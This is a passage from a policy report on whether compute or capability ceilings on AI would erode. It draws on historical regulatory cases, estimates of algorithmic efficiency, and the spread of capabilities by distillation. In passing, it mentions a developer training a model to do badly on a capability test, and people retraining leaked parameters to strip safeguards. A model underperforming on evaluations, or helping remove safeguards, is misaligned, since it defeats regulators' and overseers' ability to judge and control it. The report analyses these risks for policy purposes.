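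Under the rule, a plant could meet the standard while polluting more than a plant that failed it. Suppose that one plant burns dirty coal that would release 10 pounds of sulphur dioxide for each million British thermal units of heat, and its scrubber removes 90% of it, so that 1 pound escapes. Another plant has no scrubber but burns clean coal that releases 0.8 pounds. Only the first plant would have met the standard.

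In 1990 Congress replaced the 90% requirement with tradable permits. From 1995 the dirtiest power companies needed a permit for every ton they emitted and could sell unused permits from their allocation. The same law extended the system to most plants from 2000, with a national limit of 8.95 million tons, about half the 1980 level. Companies could now choose how to cut emissions. In 1995 scrubbers provided 45.1% of the reduction, and switching to other fuels, such as low-sulphur coal, provided the remaining 54.9%.

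Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, compared inventions under the two systems by matching US patents on sulphur dioxide control with data on the costs and performance of scrubbers at individual power plants up to 1997. He found no rise in patenting after 1990, although economists generally expect a market in permits to produce more invention than a fixed requirement does. Patents had peaked earlier, while the scrubber requirement was in force.

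The kind of invention did change. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but did not help them remove more sulphur, while patents from the 1990s did both. Popp attributes this to incentives. Under the old rule, a company had to have a scrubber but gained nothing by exceeding the 90% target, so it wanted a cheaper one. Under the permit system, it could sell a permit for every extra ton it removed.

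Popp compares two periods in one country, so something else that changed around 1990 could have contributed. The permit scheme also gave companies extra allowances for installing equipment that removed at least 90%, so some of the gain may come from that bonus and not from trading. Still, the result fits the incentives. Both versions of the rule encouraged inventions that made it easier to comply, and neither defeated its own aim.

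Popp also raises the possibility, without testing it, that companies have a reason not to improve a technology if regulators tighten the standard whenever the technology improves. This "ratchet effect" would matter for a compute ceiling that regulators lowered as algorithms improved. Each published saving could reduce a company's allowance, so companies might do less research on efficiency or keep their discoveries secret. That would reduce induced erosion, but it would also hide from regulators how far the baseline had moved.

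The sulphur rules worked best in separating the harm from the product, and that is where the comparison with AI is weakest. Engineers can remove sulphur without changing the electricity that customers buy, but the AI capabilities that worry regulators are often the ones customers pay for. Better scrubbers also reduce pollution, while more efficient training methods allow more capable models for the same money.

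### Fuel economy and horsepower

Since the 1970s, US law has required each car manufacturer's new vehicles to reach a minimum average fuel economy under the CAFE standards. In *Automobiles on Steroids*, Knittel (2011) studied how much car technology had improved and how manufacturers had used the improvement. He estimated how much fuel economy a manufacturer gives up for extra weight or engine power, and how that trade-off changed each year as technology advanced.

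If weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels, he found, fuel economy could have risen by nearly 60% between 1980 and 2006. Instead, manufacturers used much of the technological progress to make cars heavier and more powerful. When Congress adopted tougher standards in 2007, manufacturers could meet them largely by ending the growth in weight and power.

The old standards did not fail outright. They set a minimum and left manufacturers free to use any further progress as they liked, but drivers saved far less fuel than the technology allowed. Fuel prices also gave manufacturers a reason to improve fuel economy. Between 2004 and 2008, petrol prices rose by over 70% and the fuel economy of new cars rose by about 10%. Knittel's 60% includes progress from every cause, so it is not a measure of how much improvement the standards caused.

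A cap on training compute is like a limit on a car's fuel use per mile, because developers can still use better algorithms to build stronger models. A cap on ability would be like a limit on horsepower.

Improvements spread more slowly in cars than in AI models. A better engine reaches the road only as people replace their old cars, which takes many years. An AI developer can use a better training method in its next run, and a new version of a model can reach every user on the day of its release.

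### Air conditioners and water heaters

Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1999), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, developed a method for separating improvements caused by outside pressure from those that would have happened anyway, and applied it to household appliances. Manufacturers faced pressure from both government efficiency standards and energy prices, so this case tests Hicks's idea as much as it tests regulation.

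They collected descriptions and prices from old Sears catalogues and other public sources, covering 735 models of room air conditioner sold from 1958 to 1993, 275 models of central air conditioner and 415 models of gas water heater. For each product they estimated how the cost of making it depends on what it can do. For central air conditioners the formula was

ln k = α + β₁ ln f + β₂ ln c

where k is the cost of the product, f is the energy it uses and c is its cooling capacity. Cutting energy use normally makes a product more expensive, so β₁ should be negative, and it measures how steep that price is.

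Newell and colleagues then let α and β₁ change with time, the price of energy three years earlier, and the level of government efficiency standards. They chose a three-year delay because manufacturers need about that long to redesign a product line. They call the improvement autonomous if the formula shifts with time alone, and induced if it shifts with prices or standards. For AI ceilings, these correspond to baseline and induced erosion.

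All three products improved, at very different speeds:

| Product | Period | Energy efficiency, first and last year | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 1958–1993 | 5.9 to 9.0 Btu per hour per watt | 53% |
| Central air conditioners | 1967–1988 | 6.4 to 10.8 Btu per hour per watt | 69% |
| Gas water heaters | 1962–1993 | 0.94 to 1.05 gallons heated per 1,000 Btu | 12% |

The overall rate of innovation did not depend on energy prices or regulation. Higher prices turned innovation towards saving energy for some products but not others. They also changed which technically possible models manufacturers offered for sale, and this response grew stronger once the government required efficiency labels. Minimum efficiency standards raised average efficiency as well. Even so, Newell and colleagues conclude that a "sizable portion" of the improvement was autonomous.

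Room air conditioners became about 50% more efficient between 1958 and 1993, although electricity ended the period about 9% cheaper relative to other prices. The cost of making them also fell by more than half. Electricity prices rose and fell in between, so comparing the two years does not rule out an effect of prices on efficiency.

Newell and colleagues point out that "autonomous" improvement in their model means only improvement that tracks the passage of time. Some of it may come from research spending or growing experience that they could not measure. An analyst who used past trends as the baseline for AI would face the same problem, because those trends also reflect earlier budgets and earlier expectations about regulation.

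The appliance study also had decades of data, during which energy prices both rose and fell, whereas a capability ceiling would be a single policy change in a fast-moving field. High energy prices still let manufacturers sell inefficient air conditioners to people who wanted them. A ceiling would give developers who wanted to exceed it no such choice, so it might put more pressure on them than energy prices put on manufacturers. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that pressure on an input changes the direction of invention, and encourages companies to use existing designs, more readily than it speeds invention up.

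### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law becomes much more demanding once a company has 50 employees. This affects research indirectly, because successful inventions make a company grow. For a firm with 49 employees, a good new product may bring the extra legal burden as well as extra sales.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies this using data on individual French firms over time. The share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees, the size at which the regulation applies. Firms there also increase their innovation less when demand for their products rises. The paper uses these patterns to estimate a model of the whole economy, which implies that the regulation lowers total innovation by about 5.4%, a loss equivalent to a 2.2% fall in consumption. Four-fifths of the loss arises because individual firms innovate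 less, and the rest because the rules leave too much activity in small firms and discourage new ones.

Only incremental innovation suffers. The Cato Institute's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, a brief on the same research, explains that a firm that innovates despite the cost will try to "swing for the fence" so that it does not land just above 50 employees. Regulation also pushed inventions toward automation that replaces workers, as Hicks would have expected, since the rules make labour more expensive. The study does not examine whether the rules protect workers as intended, so it does not show whether their aim was defeated, but a law that encourages employers to automate jobs away works against that aim at least a little.

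The drop just below the line is direct evidence, but the 5.4% estimate for the whole country also depends on the model's assumptions about how firms grow and compete.

The French case is a reason not to assume that every limit on AI would stimulate research. It is more like a ceiling on capability than a cap on compute. A French firm approaches the threshold by succeeding, as does a developer whose model nears the highest permitted capability, so either may lose interest in small improvements. A developer under a compute cap can succeed without getting any closer to the cap. The analogy with a capability ceiling is imperfect, because a French firm can pay the extra cost and keep growing. No developer could lawfully exceed a capability ceiling, so developers would not have the same reason to attempt a large advance that took them well past it.

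### The six cases compared

| Case | What the rule or price acted on | What inventors did | Main figures | Did it defeat the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Exports above a speed in Mtops | Linked many ordinary processors; US firms did so for commercial reasons | Threshold rose from 195 to 190,000 in eleven years | Largely, but mostly through baseline progress |
| German warships | Weight of each ship | Saved weight by welding and diesel engines, and added guns | 15% off the hull; ships 6–23% over the limit | Partly, with much help from cheating |
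| Sulphur dioxide | Use of scrubbers, then total tons emitted | Made scrubbers cheaper, then also more effective | Patenting did not rise after 1990 | No |
| Fuel economy | Average fuel use per mile | Added weight and power | Nearly 60% gain possible by 2006 | Partly |
| Appliances | Energy prices, labels and minimum efficiency | Offered more efficient models | Efficiency gains of 12–69%, a sizable portion autonomous | No |
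| French firms | Number of employees | Innovated less just below the line, and automated | Innovation 5.4% lower | Unknown |

We cannot estimate from six cases how likely a capability ceiling is to undermine itself, partly because people remember spectacular failures better than limits that quietly worked. The cases do suggest two lessons, which need testing against the details.

### Limits on a proxy

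A proxy is something regulators can measure that stands for something they care about. Tons stood for naval power, Mtops for military usefulness, and fuel per mile for a country's total oil use. The cases suggest that when regulators limit a proxy, people tend to work around it. German designers did so deliberately. Car manufacturers did so while complying fully with the rule, because buyers wanted power, which the standards did not measure.

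In *H200*, a newsletter article about recent chip controls, Lewis writes that the supercomputer limit failed in two ways. Buyers could combine chips that fell below the threshold, and chips improved so steadily that officials had to keep updating it. Only combining weaker chips is a way around the proxy. A regulator could respond to that by counting whole clusters, but no redefinition would have stopped ordinary chips from getting faster.

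Mtops was also a poor measure of what a machine could do. Goodman and colleagues noted that it ignored memory and the speed of the links between processors. A network of workstations could match a supercomputer at tasks that split into independent pieces, such as rendering images, but not at weather prediction, where processors must constantly exchange data. Training FLOP has a similar weakness because it leaves out the computation a model uses while answering.

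But a proxy can remain effective for a long time. Goodman and colleagues judge that controls on computers were "effective beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War, when a few companies sold a small number of enormous machines and kept track of them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) argues that CoCom as a whole failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and that its growing scope weakened enforcement. Both can be right, because supercomputers were easier to monitor than most goods. A proxy seems to work for as long as people have no good substitute for it. AI developers can already make up for less training compute with more inference and better algorithms, so a cap on training compute starts out weaker than the Cold War limits did.

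The greatest difference between AI and all six cases is the cost of copying. A power company has to build each scrubber and a navy has to build each ship, but software costs almost nothing to copy. The one small example in this history is from 1995, when anyone could download free software that joined ordinary workstations into a cluster. Goodman and colleagues considered most such clusters uncontrollable. The National Academies, advising the US government in the early 1990s, thought it impractical to expect laws to control unauthorised flows of technical data over networks.

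The value of a leak depends on whether it reveals a training method or the trained model itself. Someone who learns a more efficient training method can build a forbidden model more cheaply, but still needs chips and data. Someone who gets the trained model pays only to run it. Either way, the six cases probably understate how far an induced discovery in AI would spread. They provide less evidence about whether a ceiling would induce more discoveries in the first place, and the appliance and French studies suggest that it might not.

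### Limits on the harm itself

When a rule targets a harm directly, the easiest way to comply may be to reduce the harm. Popp's study of scrubbers is the best evidence for this, because the industry and the pollutant stayed the same while the rule changed. Research co-authored by the historian David Hounshell also supports this for nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power stations. Patents in Japan, Germany and the United States show that inventors did not develop the control technologies until governments had imposed strict rules.

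Strictness may explain part of both results, so they do not prove that targeting the harm was what mattered. The French case also shows that a rule can discourage invention when progress itself triggers the burden. The 1977 scrubber requirement fixed the method and the removal percentage but still led to cheaper scrubbers. A clumsy rule can steer invention in a useful direction as long as what it pushes people to improve also helps reduce the harm.

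This lesson is hard to apply to AI because nobody can measure danger the way an inspector measures tons of sulphur dioxide. Measured ability is more closely related to harm than FLOP is, but a test score is still a proxy, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. A narrower rule might work better. If a rule forbade models that help people make biological weapons, for example, developers would have a reason to find ways to remove that knowledge while keeping the model's other abilities, much as a scrubber removes sulphur dioxide while the power plant keeps generating electricity.

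Even then, copying would weaken the result. Someone with a copy of a model's parameters can retrain it in private to undo a safeguard, then pass on the altered copy. A scrubber, by contrast, stays on the chimney, and an inspector can detect the emissions if the plant turns it off.

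## How fast does the cost of a given AI capability fall?

During the 1990s, the US government's threshold for a supercomputer rose about 1.9-fold a year, fast enough to erode its export controls within a decade. Estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given AI capability falls range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. A limit could last for years at the low end of that range but only months at the high end, not counting any innovation that the limit itself induced. The estimates vary this much partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers are measuring different things.

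### How researchers measure efficiency

In principle, researchers can measure efficiency by comparing the training compute of two models with the same test score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, explains why this is hard in practice. The comparison requires each model's training compute, ability and release date. Companies often keep the compute secret, and models soon reach the maximum score on tests, so researchers can rarely follow one measure of ability for long.

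Some researchers pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a line through them. When the line rests on only a few models, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve 5^12-fold in a year, or about 240 million times.

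Others fit a statistical model, such as

S = k ln F + b

where S is a model's score, F is its training compute, k is how much extra compute raises the score, and b is the quality of the methods and data. Some invented numbers show how it works. If the best score rises in a year by as much as 24 times more compute would have raised it with the old methods, and the developer used only four times more, better methods supplied the remaining factor of six. But if k were half as large, the same rise in score would be worth 24 × 24 = 576 times more compute, and the methods' share would be 144. So the answer depends heavily on k, and researchers can estimate k only from models of different sizes built with the same methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), who arrived at a gain of 6 times a year, had 12 such models, all from Meta's Llama families.

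The earliest well-known estimate concerned image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute an image classifier needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, fell 43-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite later work in which the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months up to 2022. For language models, the standard reference is Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated a threefold efficiency gain each year from 2012 to 2023.

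### What the newer estimates count

Ho and colleagues (2024) counted only efficiency gains in pretraining. The much higher figures since then come mainly from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher counted anything that reduces the training compute needed to match an existing model, including distillation and reinforcement learning. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten tests. For each score on the index, he fitted a trend line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The median efficiency gain across scores was 16× a year, and an average that gave more weight to scores with better data was about 60×.

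The yearly fall in compute ranged from 2 times to 30,000 times across individual score levels. Part of the spread comes from wasteful first attempts. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute. The difference did not come from a tenfold discovery made that week. After a critic raised this, Scher removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model. The median stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44, and the critic accepted that these models did not drive the result. The critic still thought the figures were too high, partly because newer models are more likely to have trained for the tests. Their forecasts for one score level ended up close, with Scher expecting compute to fall twentyfold over the following year and the critic expecting about thirteenfold.

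The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model performed better and took about a tenth of the compute to train. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model costs more to run, because it reasons at length before answering. Some of the saving in training has therefore moved to inference, which a cap on training FLOP would not cover.

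| Estimate | Models and period | What it counts | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Language models, 2012–2023 | Pretraining only | 3 (range 1.5–64) |
| Scher | Language models, 2023–2025 | Cheapest way to match an existing score | 16–60; best guess 20 (range 2–200) |
| Epoch AI | Language models, early 2026 | All training compute, including reinforcement learning | Best guess 10 (range 2–50) |

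*The Closing Window* reports that the cost of a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Which end of that range applies to a ceiling depends on whether anyone has already built the capability. Scher distinguishes catch-up, in which developers match an existing ability, from frontier progress, in which they reach a new one. Catch-up is usually faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. If a treaty stopped everyone from building an ability, there would be no leader to copy, and the ceiling would erode at the slower frontier rate. If a laboratory had already built the ability and a rule only kept it from the public, catch-up could begin as soon as someone obtained the model's outputs or parameters.

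### Where the gains come from

Efficiency gains of 10 times a year would compound to roughly a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. That is puzzling because the two models have broadly similar designs. Epoch AI suggests that the gains could come from better data and from methods whose benefit grows with scale.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better text made training 12 times more efficient over the period, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year.

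Patel and Han warn that the result may not hold for large models, which have room to learn from both mediocre and good text. They also think efficiency understates the value of better recipes, because much of the research on recipes went into making very large training runs possible. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates a gain of only about 1.6 times a year with data and model size held fixed.

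In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their small experiments accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest appeared only when they examined how the methods behaved as training compute increased. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trends to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. That is a long extrapolation, since none of the experiments went above 10^18.

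If this is right, a cap on training compute would slow baseline erosion, because developers would lose the gains that come from using existing methods in ever larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that the correction is small if companies measure their progress every few months at their current scale, as he guesses they do. But a regulator would rely on past estimates that span many years and an enormous growth in compute, so the correction to those estimates could be large.

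Better data would undermine a cap more easily. Researchers can use small models to test ways of filtering text, as Patel and Han did, and anyone can reuse a published collection of cleaned text.

### How long a gap lasts

The time until an ability slips under a ceiling, t = ln(gap) / ln(g), varies enormously across these estimates.

| Yearly gain g | Tenfold gap | 100,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
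| 1.6 | 4.9 years | 24.5 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 10.5 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 5 years |
| 60 | Under 7 months | 2.8 years |

The weakest forbidden model might take ten times as much compute to train as the best permitted one. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 100,000 times as much compute as one of 10^21 FLOP, which a single chip doing 10^15 operations a second could finish in about 12 days. *The Closing Window* warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer chip.

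The formula assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate at every scale, so the right-hand column is the less reliable one. Someone training on a single chip can't use gains that appear only in huge runs. If efficiency at small scales improved less than a hundredfold between 2012 and 2023, it grew by a factor of at most about 1.5 a year, and at that rate the larger gap would last more than 27 years. Distillation could shorten that time a great deal, but only if there were a stronger model to copy.

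Any efficiency gains that limits induce shorten a gap by raising g, the yearly gain. Raising g from 3 to 4 increases ln(g) by about 26%, which cuts the life of any gap by about a fifth. That is five months for a tenfold gap, as in the earlier example, and about 2.2 years for a 100,000-fold gap. If g were already 20, the same proportional increase in ln(g) would reduce the life of a tenfold gap from nine months to about seven.

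These effects are small compared with the uncertainty about the baseline. If costs fall 60-fold a year rather than 3-fold, a tenfold gap closes a year and a half sooner, a difference more than three times as large as the induced effect in the example. If a ceiling failed after 20 months instead of 25, a regulator could not tell from the efficiency data alone whether the ceiling had sped up research or the original estimate of the baseline rate had been slightly low.

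### The acceleration of 2026

Most of these estimates use data up to 2025. The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have since published suggest that progress sped up in 2026, but it is unclear by how much.

Pachocki released the losses of 13 OpenAI models, measured on held-out text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain, of the independent evaluator METR, got their sevenfold acceleration by fitting two straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which means perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year. According to 机器之心, METR gave a range of 4 to 10 for the speed-up, and a broader index of AI ability had not accelerated as much.

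Anthropic's loss also began falling faster, but the change was smaller. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 and 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, a fall of about 0.018 a year. Between April and November 2026, counting unreleased models, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225, or about 0.043 a year, 2.4 times as fast. The two companies' loss levels are not comparable, because loss depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

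Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises some doubts about OpenAI's figures. GPT-4 and GPT-4o divide text into tokens differently, and the chart may not correct for that. OpenAI also admits that it held back only a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely.

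The LessWrong user gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use for large runs. On this account, the steep slope is a one-off. Mowshowitz's reading of the chart fits the claim that pretraining stalled, since he sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, OpenAI built up an overhang without any rule causing it, and the later jump resembles what Larsen and colleagues expect when a cap on pretraining lifts.

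Neither company's curve gives a value for g, because loss also reflects bigger budgets and doesn't capture anything done after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, yet their scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose from 130 to 140.5. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss gained ability about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%.

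### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

Sam McCandlish gave better evidence about efficiency on 4 December 2026, when he disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to 机器之心, he added that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

Kaplan said on the same day that algorithmic progress now accounts for most of the growth in ability, so total training compute predicts what a model can do much less well than the model's loss does. He added that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it didn't limit its own pace. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

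The scale of spending supports him. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the three months to the end of September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The European Commission once estimated that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost tens of millions of euros. At the same price per FLOP, a run of 10^26 would cost hundreds of millions, or about 1% to 2% of Anthropic's annual spending. A rule that limits only the size of the largest run would leave nearly all of that budget unrestricted.

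California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. A model below that threshold can be among the strongest in the world and still not meet the definition. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25. By the formula above, this tenfold cut would keep a given capability covered by the laws for another 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, or one more year if efficiency rises tenfold each year.

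McCandlish said "most" models, so some may have exceeded 10^26, and he gave no figures for individual models. The totals would also be higher under a law that counted the compute used for synthetic data, or for later changes to a model, rather than only a single run. But his statement is enough to show that a ceiling of 10^26 can't be relied on to stop anything stronger than the models of 2025.

### The price of running a model

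Most people who use an AI capability pay a company to run a model and never train one, so the price of inference matters as much to them as the cost of training does to a developer. The available figures run to late 2025. Scher found that the price per token for a given score had been falling by a factor of about 37 a year at the median score level and 82 a year on his weighted average. OpenAI has suggested a factor of 40 a year, and Epoch AI found factors of 9, 40 and 900 a year for three levels of capability.

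Prices per token exaggerate the fall, because newer models write far more tokens for each answer. *Price of Progress*, a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, measured the cost of completing a whole test and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that fall came from cheaper chips and competition among sellers. After trying to remove both effects, the researchers attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

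*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this figure with two others, an estimate of 3 times a year by Ho and colleagues (2024) and a guess of 4 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and notes that they agree well. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because one figure is for the cost of running models and another is for the cost of pretraining them, and the two could easily have differed.

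Buyers of a permitted ability gain from cheaper chips and price wars just as much as from better algorithms, so the overall price drop of 5 to 10 times a year is the more useful figure for judging how quickly an ability becomes affordable.

### Who gains when the cost falls

Pilz and colleagues analyse how falling costs affect developers with different budgets. They count gains in both algorithms and hardware, because both affect what a budget can buy. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The price performance of machine learning chips has doubled about every two years, which is a gain of about 1.4 times a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency, this makes a given capability about 4.2 times cheaper each year.

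Cheaper training lets more people reach existing capabilities (the access effect) and raises the capability each budget can achieve (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical "Capability X" and three groups: companies that spend heavily to lead the field, companies that spend a moderate amount, and individuals or academics with little to spend. The leaders reach X first. Better methods then bring it within reach of the middle group and finally of everyone, but by then the leaders have reached stronger capabilities.

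This lead means that the leaders discover a dangerous capability first and have some time to prepare defences, such as systems that detect attacks by weaker models. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this always works, because some technologies favour the attacker. For example, even a very good model might not find a cure for a toxin designed by a somewhat weaker one.

The paper also describes performance ceilings, levels beyond which a better model is no longer more useful. For example, computers had essentially solved the reading of handwritten digits by the early 2000s. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, they stop gaining from the performance effect, but the access effect continues, so everyone else catches up. A legal cap on ability would create such a ceiling. By the formula, a developer with a thousandth of the leaders' compute would match the best permitted model in 6.3 years if efficiency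 improved threefold a year, or in 3 years if it improved tenfold. The leaders would lose their head start, though they could still run many more copies for defence.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that small developers would catch up even without a cap. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief, summarises their model, in which a leading developer multiplies its spending by 3.6 each year while a "meek" one keeps its budget at $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The leader pulls ahead at first, but the gap in loss then shrinks.

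The reason is the shape of the scaling laws. Researchers find that loss approaches a floor as compute grows, and each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before. The gap in loss between two models can never exceed the weaker model's distance from the floor, and falling costs reduce that distance. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute halves the distance, that both developers start at a distance of 1, and that costs fall by a factor of 4.2 each year.

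| Year | Distance from the floor, fixed budget | Distance from the floor, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.01 | Almost 0 | 0.01 |

If AI develops this way, rules aimed at a few large companies will work only for a while, and the MIT researchers conclude that governments may eventually have to regulate data, algorithms and research as well.

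The assumption about spending has held up. According to Epoch AI, compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, close to the model's factor of 3.6. The claim that a small gap in loss means a small gap in ability is more doubtful. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 differ by 0.013 in loss but by nearly ten points on the company's index, about the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7. Some of that difference comes from reinforcement learning, which the scaling laws for loss do not describe.

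Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson concede that their model might fail if AI systems learn from synthetic data or from their own attempts at tasks, since they could then acquire skills that no human text contains. They also make an exception for contests, where success depends on being better than an opponent. This exception covers much of what worries governments, because cyberattack and defence is a contest in which a developer slightly ahead may win most of the time.

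The model also assumes that every developer gets the same algorithms at the same time. In practice, the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. In the 2026 figures, their losses fall faster than before, though losses should fall more slowly as a field nears the lowest loss it can reach. Convergence may still come in the long run, but there is no sign in these curves that it has begun.

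## How do distillation, quantisation and cheaper inference spread a capability?

Cheaper training helps only people who train models, but a capability can also spread without anyone repeating the original training run. Developers can train a small model on a strong model's outputs, store a model in less memory, or run it with less computation per answer. A rule that counts the operations in large training runs does not directly restrict any of these methods.

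### Distillation

Researchers call the model that learns in distillation the student and the model it copies the teacher. In the original form of the method, the student learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and take some invented numbers:

| Next word | Teacher | Student before training | Student after training |
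|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Sydney | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If p is the teacher's probability for a word and q is the student's, training lowers the sum

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

which is zero when the two columns match. Here it falls from 0.37 to 0.04. The student learns more than the right answer, because the teacher's numbers also show that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne. Trainers often flatten the teacher's probabilities so that the small ones count for more. Taking square roots and rescaling turns 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 into 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10.

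Most companies sell only the text their models write, so outsiders rarely see these probabilities. They can still collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them token by token. One answer carries less information than a full list of probabilities. But if the teacher gives "Sydney" a probability of 8%, it will write "Sydney" about 8% of the time when asked the same question repeatedly, and the student will learn this pattern. Outsiders therefore need more text than they would with the probabilities, but no other kind of access.

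DeepSeek tried distillation on a large scale with DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight reasoning model it released in January 2025. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results on three tests. AIME is an exam for strong American secondary-school mathematicians, and MATH is a broader set of competition problems. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so guessing would score about 25%.

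| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model scored close to its teacher. The smallest still solved most of the MATH problems, but its AIME score was almost two-thirds lower than the teacher's, and it did little better than guessing on GPQA.

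A student can also do better than the same model trained without a teacher. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, which reached 47% on AIME. *DAPO* (2025) describes a better reinforcement learning method that raised this to 50% in half as many training steps. The distilled version scored 72.6%, so in this case learning from a teacher improved the score far more than the better algorithm did.

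Distilling R1 takes little compute. Epoch AI estimates that it requires around 4 billion tokens of text. Using the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, one pass over that text with the 32-billion-parameter student takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 itself took about five thousand times as much, 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A single chip doing 10^15 operations a second would need about nine days for the student's pass, if it could hold the model and run at full speed. This excludes the pretraining of the Qwen model, which anyone can download.

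Fewer training examples can be enough for some tasks. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares DeepSeek's students with Qwen models trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples of long reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on the small dataset scored about the same on GPQA (60.1% against 59.6%), slightly lower on MATH (87.0% against 91.4%) and far lower on AIME (36.7% against 83.3%). AIME has only about 30 questions a year, so its scores are rough, but that gap is too large to be noise. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained on the small dataset also scored far lower on MATH (42.6% against 81.8%).

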